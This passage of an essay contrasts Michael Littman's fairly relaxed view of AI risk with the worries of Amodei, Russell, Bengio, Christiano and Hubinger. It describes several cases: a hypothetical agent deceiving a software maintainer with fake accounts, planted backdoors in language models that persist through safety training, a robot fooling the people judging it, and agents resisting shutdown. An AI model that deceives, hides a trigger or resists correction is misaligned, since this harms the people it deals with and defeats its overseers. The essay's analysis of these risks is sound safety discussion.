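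Those studies mostly measured moods over minutes, though, and fear can also determine what people choose to work on for years. Physicists who were afraid of a German atomic bomb did much of the conceptual work on the American one. A researcher can also be playful while working on a problem that would be terrible to leave unsolved. Littman's advice may well be good, but it is about how to work on the danger, not how large the danger is.

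When Nielson pressed him on which fears were exaggerated, Littman said the science-fiction outcomes were overblown, as were some of the societal ones, because people are very adaptive. If we take things in stride, he said, "we're going to be fine. We're going to be great." He didn't think it was "party time", and he wanted the public to be "appropriately wary", but he sounded much less alarmed than he had five years earlier, when he warned that social media might destroy society.

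Later in the interview he said a problem with relying on adaptation is that newspapers, podcasts and scientific papers spread knowledge about AI too slowly to keep up with changes in the technology. He thought this knowledge should spread the way developers now distribute software, with continual updates to everyone who uses AI and "bug reports" about what was going wrong sent back to the people who build it. He suggested a new profession of intermediaries to carry the information, but did not know who would run or pay for such a network.

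This is one of his more useful ideas, and it makes his optimism conditional on society learning about as fast as AI changes. In April 2026, Stanford HAI's *Introducing the 2026 AI Index Report* concluded that this was not happening, and that the systems needed to govern, evaluate and understand AI are "falling dangerously behind".

### Who is in charge

In September 2025, Littman said on the podcast of Amii, a Canadian AI institute, that AI is only a set of ideas, or perhaps software, and that "it's not an evil spirit". Amii's *Why AI isn't as scary as you think with Michael Littman* (2025) also quotes him as saying "we're the people, we're in charge here. Programs are not in charge".

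This can mean that people have the right to decide what programs do, or that programs in fact do what people decide. The first is easy to accept, but the second depends on how the program was trained and what it can do. Suppose a company gives an AI agent internet access and asks it to get a change accepted into software that a volunteer maintains, and the volunteer says no. If training has rewarded the agent only for getting changes accepted, it might create fake accounts to pressure the volunteer.

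People would be in charge of this agent in an important sense, since they chose its task, connected it to the internet, and could switch it off. But it would still have deceived a stranger without anyone asking it to, and its operators could stop it only once they noticed.

A program doesn't need an evil spirit, or any malice, to pursue a task by means its operators would forbid, as the trading program did in 2010. Everyone could see share prices falling then, but an agent that can deceive people may also hide what it is doing. Littman's remark is true of who ought to be in charge, and may still be largely true of who is, but it gives no reason to expect that to last as models become more capable.

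### Work

Littman told Nielson that the common fear that AI will leave people with nothing to do rests on a misunderstanding of what they bring to their jobs. He thought that for the foreseeable future the tools would be much better at supporting workers than at replacing them. Programming was his main example. A chatbot can now do a first-year homework assignment, but somebody still has to decide what a large program should do, divide it into parts and explain each part clearly. In his own research, people trained in programming were better than others at giving instructions in plain English, even to another person.

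The evidence so far supports him about experienced workers more than about beginners. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from a large US payroll company to show that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Employment among older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. The losses were concentrated where people used AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. The Next Web's *Stanford's annual AI report finds a widening gap between AI insiders* (2026) reports that the 2026 AI Index also found that employment was already falling among younger workers in exposed fields.

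Littman's own description of programming suggests why. Experienced programmers do more of the organising and explaining, while beginners get the well-specified pieces, which a chatbot can do from a homework sheet. Other causes, such as higher interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic, may account for some of the decline, and there is no sign yet of machines replacing workers across the whole economy. But he was too quick to treat support and replacement as alternatives, because a tool that supports a senior programmer can also replace a junior one.

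### The 2026 report

The third AI100 report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, came out on 10 November 2026. Littman's official biography at Brown describes him as chair of AI100's standing committee, but AI100 itself names Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto as chair, so the biography is probably out of date. According to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), a separate panel of twelve, chaired by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, wrote *AI Goes Mainstream*. It is not a statement of Littman's views.

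Some of the panel's findings match his views. The panel thinks scaling is running short of new data and affordable computing power, as he would have expected, although it also expects smarter algorithms and longer reasoning to take over. It found that AI's effect does not yet show up in macroeconomic data or companies' returns, which counts against mass replacement of workers so far. His 2015 worry about who gets to steer the technology has become much broader. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the panel's twelve takeaways, including that the public has had little say in how AI is developed and that a small number of US and Chinese actors dominate work at the frontier.

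In the tenth takeaway, the panel writes that AI risks "once seen as pure science fiction" are now emerging. Littman had used almost the same phrase in 2015 to dismiss the idea that superintelligent machines would enslave or destroy humanity. None of the twelve takeaways mentions extinction or superintelligence, so the panel has not endorsed the scenario he rejected. It does single out cybersecurity as an area where people abuse powerful AI systems and where the systems themselves might cause real-world harm.

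### What changed and what did not

In 2015 Littman asked for a discussion "within the realm of reason" and wanted to leave robot uprisings to Hollywood. Ten years later he would not call the fear of them irrational. ChatGPT can't fully explain the change, because he had started to soften before it existed. In 2020 he told Fridman that the superintelligence story was compelling and that very smart people believed it. Littman said he was "kind of" on board with the writer Sam Harris's argument that AI must eventually become a concern if progress continues, though Harris gives no date.

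Littman's tone towards people who fear catastrophe has become much gentler, but he still thinks that their fear shouldn't keep anyone up at night. He now explains his colleagues' fear in a form that his technical objections of 2015 don't address. He sounded more optimistic about the harms to society in 2025 than he had in 2020.

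## Where he differs from colleagues who fear catastrophe

In July 2017 Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer trying to decide how seriously to take the risk from superintelligence, published interviews with Littman and Dario Amodei five days apart. Amodei was then a research scientist at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, which he now runs. The interviews are the closest thing there is to a debate between Littman and someone who fears catastrophe.

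### Two interviews in one week

Kaufman asked Littman about "prosaic AGI", a term Kaufman took from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. It means AGI built with existing methods, chiefly deep neural networks and reinforcement learning, without any new understanding of how intelligence works. If AGI will be prosaic, researchers can start working on safety now, because they can already experiment on early versions of the systems they fear.

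Littman did not think prosaic AGI was possible. In *Conversation with Michael Littman*, he says that working with deep learning had left him less impressed by it. The published results he tried to replicate often depended on many settings being in just the right range, and other researchers had the same trouble. Later that year, Peter Henderson and colleagues ran one reinforcement learning algorithm ten times, changing only the random numbers it started from, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The averages differed so much that they could have come from two different algorithms.

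Littman concluded that nobody could yet do productive work on the risk from superintelligence because AGI was still many breakthroughs away. He also worried that people in the AI risk community were making deductions that were consistent with each other but untested against the world. He thought that if they couldn't tell whether they were making progress, they probably weren't. He gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which then worked mostly on mathematical theory, as an example, though he said he wasn't trying to single it out.

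Kaufman then raised *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei, Christiano and four others. It describes practical problems, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase to clean faster. Littman had only skimmed it. He said that getting better at specifying what we care about was a great research problem, and he was working on it himself. But he thought this research was useful for today's technology and not for long-term safety, because nobody knew what AGI would look like.

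Like Littman, Amodei wanted safety research to be useful right away, partly because that gives researchers an empirical feedback loop, but he disagreed about what the research was for. In *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), he said that an intelligent system predicts what will happen, acts on its predictions and has goals. Researchers had mostly worked on prediction and action, he said, because the goal is easy to state in problems like winning at Go. If those abilities got too far ahead, people might reach AGI with little experience of giving machines complicated goals, and get them wrong.

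His example was a method that his group had just published for teaching a goal that nobody can write down. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second network learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score *r*, so that

P(person prefers clip A to clip B) = e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B))

The system then uses reinforcement learning to earn high scores, and shows the person more clips to compare where the predictions are least certain. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make.

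Kaufman suspected prosaic AGI was the real point of disagreement, so he asked Littman to suppose it was possible. Littman found this hard to imagine. He thought loss of control probably still wouldn't be among the most urgent problems, but he wasn't sure. Amodei told Kaufman that if AGI needed only extensions of existing methods and a lot of scaling, it would come sooner and the risk would be much higher.

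In a follow-up email, Littman wrote that the AI risk community was assuming without support that more computation produces more of "whatever is powerful about intelligence". Physicists can work out the structure of a distant galaxy because they know what more energy or gravity does. Littman thought it was a mistake to treat intelligence as a physical quantity and extrapolate it the same way.

Three years later, a team that included Amodei and the physicist Jared Kaplan did something very like this. They measured how the loss of a language model, its error in predicting text, falls as developers spend more computation *C* on training it efficiently:

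loss ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computation cuts the loss by about 11%. The relationship held over many orders of magnitude, and laboratories spent billions of dollars expecting it to continue. The models did become far more capable, so extrapolating from computation worked much better than Littman expected. But he was right that loss is not the same as intelligence. The formula predicts the size of the error, not when a model will be able to write a working program or deceive its user.

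### The statements of 2023

The two public warnings that came out while Littman was in government called for different things. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), known as the pause letter, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts were to write shared safety rules, and outside experts were to check that laboratories followed them. The letter has 31,810 signatures.

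The letter raises four worries: that machines will flood the media with propaganda, that they will take all the jobs, that nonhuman minds will eventually replace us, and that we will lose control of our civilisation. Someone could sign it because they worry about propaganda, yet find the idea of nonhuman minds replacing us far-fetched.

Peter Stone, who had chaired the committee that oversaw Littman's AI100 panel, signed the letter calling for a pause. He told Wired (*In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*) that he didn't agree with everything in it and was not personally concerned about existential dangers. He was bothered that OpenAI had released GPT-4 before anyone had had time to learn how people might use and misuse ChatGPT. Littman expects people to learn to control AI as they build it, which also takes time. Stone's example suggests that someone can share Littman's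 view of doom and still want AI developers to slow down.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is harder to sign, for other reasons. Its one sentence says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability, so someone who put the risk at 1% could sign it, but a person whose estimate was epsilon could hardly do so sincerely.

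*Do You Agree With The Petition To Pause ChatGPT Development?* (Losey, 2023) reproduces an early, incomplete list of people who signed the pause letter. It includes Stone but not Littman. Neither man is among the hundreds of names that the Center for AI Safety displays before a reader clicks for more. Both lists are partial, so they don't settle whether Littman signed.

The two lists show that people close to his work disagree with one another. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who served on his 2021 panel, appears on both. So does Andrew Barto, who laid the foundations of modern reinforcement learning with Rich Sutton. Sheila McIlraith, who now chairs AI100's standing committee, also signed the extinction statement, as did Michael Dyer, who had told Kruel that humans were certain to lose their dominance.

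### Why others are worried

Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook and signed both documents, thinks the danger comes from the way people build AI. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he describes the usual approach as writing down an objective and building a machine to pursue it. If the objective is wrong, a more capable machine does more damage, and it has a reason to stop people from correcting it. Russell would rather build machines that are unsure what people want and treat people's behaviour as evidence.

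He and three colleagues showed in 2016 why uncertainty could help. Suppose a robot is considering an action whose value to its user is *U*. The user knows *U* but the robot doesn't. If the robot simply acts, it expects E[*U*] on average, and if it switches itself off it gets 0. It can also propose the action and let the user switch it off whenever *U* is negative, which is worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. Since

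E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

the robot never does worse by leaving the decision to the user. For example, if the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10, acting is worth 2 on average and asking is worth 6. But a robot that is certain of *U* gains nothing by asking, and if the user makes enough mistakes, the robot does better to ignore the switch. Littman could accept all of this, since it is research on specifying goals. He and Russell differ on how much depends on finishing it before AGI arrives.

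Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, used to think that AGI was as far off as Littman did. In 2023 he wrote that ChatGPT had led him to cut his estimate for human-level AI from decades or even centuries to between five and twenty years. He fears agents, systems that pursue their own goals in the world, because they could resist shutdown, as Bostrom's paper-clip machine would. In 2025 he proposed instead building a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and estimate probabilities without having goals of its own. Developers could use it to check whether an agent's next action was dangerous. Bengio was one of the experts behind a European AI strategy published in September 2026. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), the strategy makes resilience to AI crises one of five urgent objectives.

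Christiano described a slow catastrophe in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). People gradually hand decisions to systems that pursue whatever is easy to measure, such as fewer reported crimes instead of less crime. Some of these systems also learn to seek influence. People eventually lose control of society, but not at any single moment. Like the chimpanzee comparison, this scenario doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion.

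In 2023 Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that it would kill most people at 11%. By September 2026 Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

Evan Hubinger's job at Anthropic is to look for ways the company's safety methods could fail. In September 2026, after a colleague resigned over similar fears, he put the chance that AI could kill all humans at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). He meant within a decade, and added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, according to *Who Can Say No?*. Neel Nanda of DeepMind also puts the risk of extinction at 10% or more, and calls that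 "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

Some of Hubinger's reasons are experimental. In 2024 he and his colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The models kept inserting the holes after standard safety training. In a similar experiment, the team trained models against examples of their own bad behaviour, and the models learned to recognise their trigger more precisely. The experiments show that ordinary safety training can fail to remove deception once it is there, and can make developers think it has gone. They do not show that models become deceptive on their own, because the researchers planted the behaviour.

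### Where other researchers stand

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked how likely it was that progress in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered this question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

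Littman's estimate of epsilon is far below the typical answer to Grace's survey question, even though he was assuming badly built AI. However, his estimate covered only extinction, while Grace's question also included disempowerment. At least half the respondents gave 5% or less, so many researchers agree with him that catastrophe is unlikely, though fewer would call the risk negligible.

The figures depend on how the question is worded and, to a great extent, on who answers it. Grace's team asked another group how likely the same outcome was to result from humans being unable to control advanced AI. That group's median was higher, at 10%, even though this is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome and so cannot be more likely than all of them together. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a similar question beforehand, the median answer was between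 40% and 60%. These results lend some support to Littman's remark to Kruel that such surveys mostly reveal researchers' state of mind.

Researchers' opinions still matter for policy, and they seem to have moved away from Littman's. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. But Stone's example shows that not everyone who wants to slow down expects extinction.

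### How the argument has moved since 2017

Littman and the worried researchers disagree about how close AGI is, whether existing methods can reach it, whether safety research can succeed before it arrives, and whether public alarm does any good.

Events have favoured the people who expected AGI early. Littman gave even odds of AGI by 2062, which was still close to the typical answer of 2060 in a 2022 survey by Grace's team. A year later, the typical answer was 2047. Nobody has built AGI yet, so Littman could still be right, but far fewer of his colleagues now expect him to be.

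Existing methods have also gone further than he thought they could. Today's leading models still combine the two ingredients Kaufman named. They also use the transformer, a network design Google researchers published less than a month before the interviews. Littman could count it among the breakthroughs he said were missing, but it is a better way to process sequences, not a discovery about how intelligence works. The same is true of most later improvements. Prosaic AGI is now a serious possibility for work done on computers, though Littman's doubts have held up much better for robots in ordinary houses.

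The evidence on safety research is more mixed. Littman thought that work on specifying goals would help with current systems but not with AGI. OpenAI later trained language models with an adapted version of the method that taught the backflip. In 2022, people preferred the answers of one of these models to those of an ordinary model more than a hundred times its size, and OpenAI then used the method to make ChatGPT. So Amodei was right that researchers could develop techniques on simple systems and carry them over to much more capable ones. But the method also made chatbots useful enough to start a commercial race, so it was not purely a gain for safety.

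The method's inventors noticed a weakness at the start. They asked people to judge whether a simulated robot hand had grasped an object, and the system learned to place the hand between the object and the camera so that it only looked like a grasp. People judging the work of a superintelligence would be much easier to fool. Littman's complaint about untestable research is now much weaker for existing models, because Hubinger and others run real experiments on them. It still applies to superintelligence, since nobody has one to test. Hubinger admits that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence, which is close to what Littman told Kaufman, but Littman concluded that it was too early to work on the problem. If AGI may be only a few years away, the same ignorance is a reason to slow down.

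Public alarm has not yet slowed AI development much. Laboratories ignored the letter requesting a six-month pause. Britain held an international summit on AI safety in November 2023 and set up an institute to test advanced models, though it might have done so without the letter. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a petition asking the US government to help slow the release of the most advanced models (CNA, *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*, 2026). In September Amodei wrote that the industry must slow down. He promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees permanently, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI.

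The public agrees with them. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report that 64% of Americans hold that view, and that about eight in ten think it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears it would give China an advantage. Alarm has changed what company leaders promise and probably what voters want, but it has not changed American policy. Littman argues that frightened people do less creative research, but that doesn't answer the worried researchers, because they are now asking for more time, which doesn't depend on creativity.

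Littman has a better case against the people he thought were overplaying the threat in 2016. Ten years have passed without a catastrophe, so anyone who called one imminent in 2016 was wrong. But in 2017 Amodei advised starting early because the date was uncertain, and the lack of a catastrophe so far does not count against that advice.
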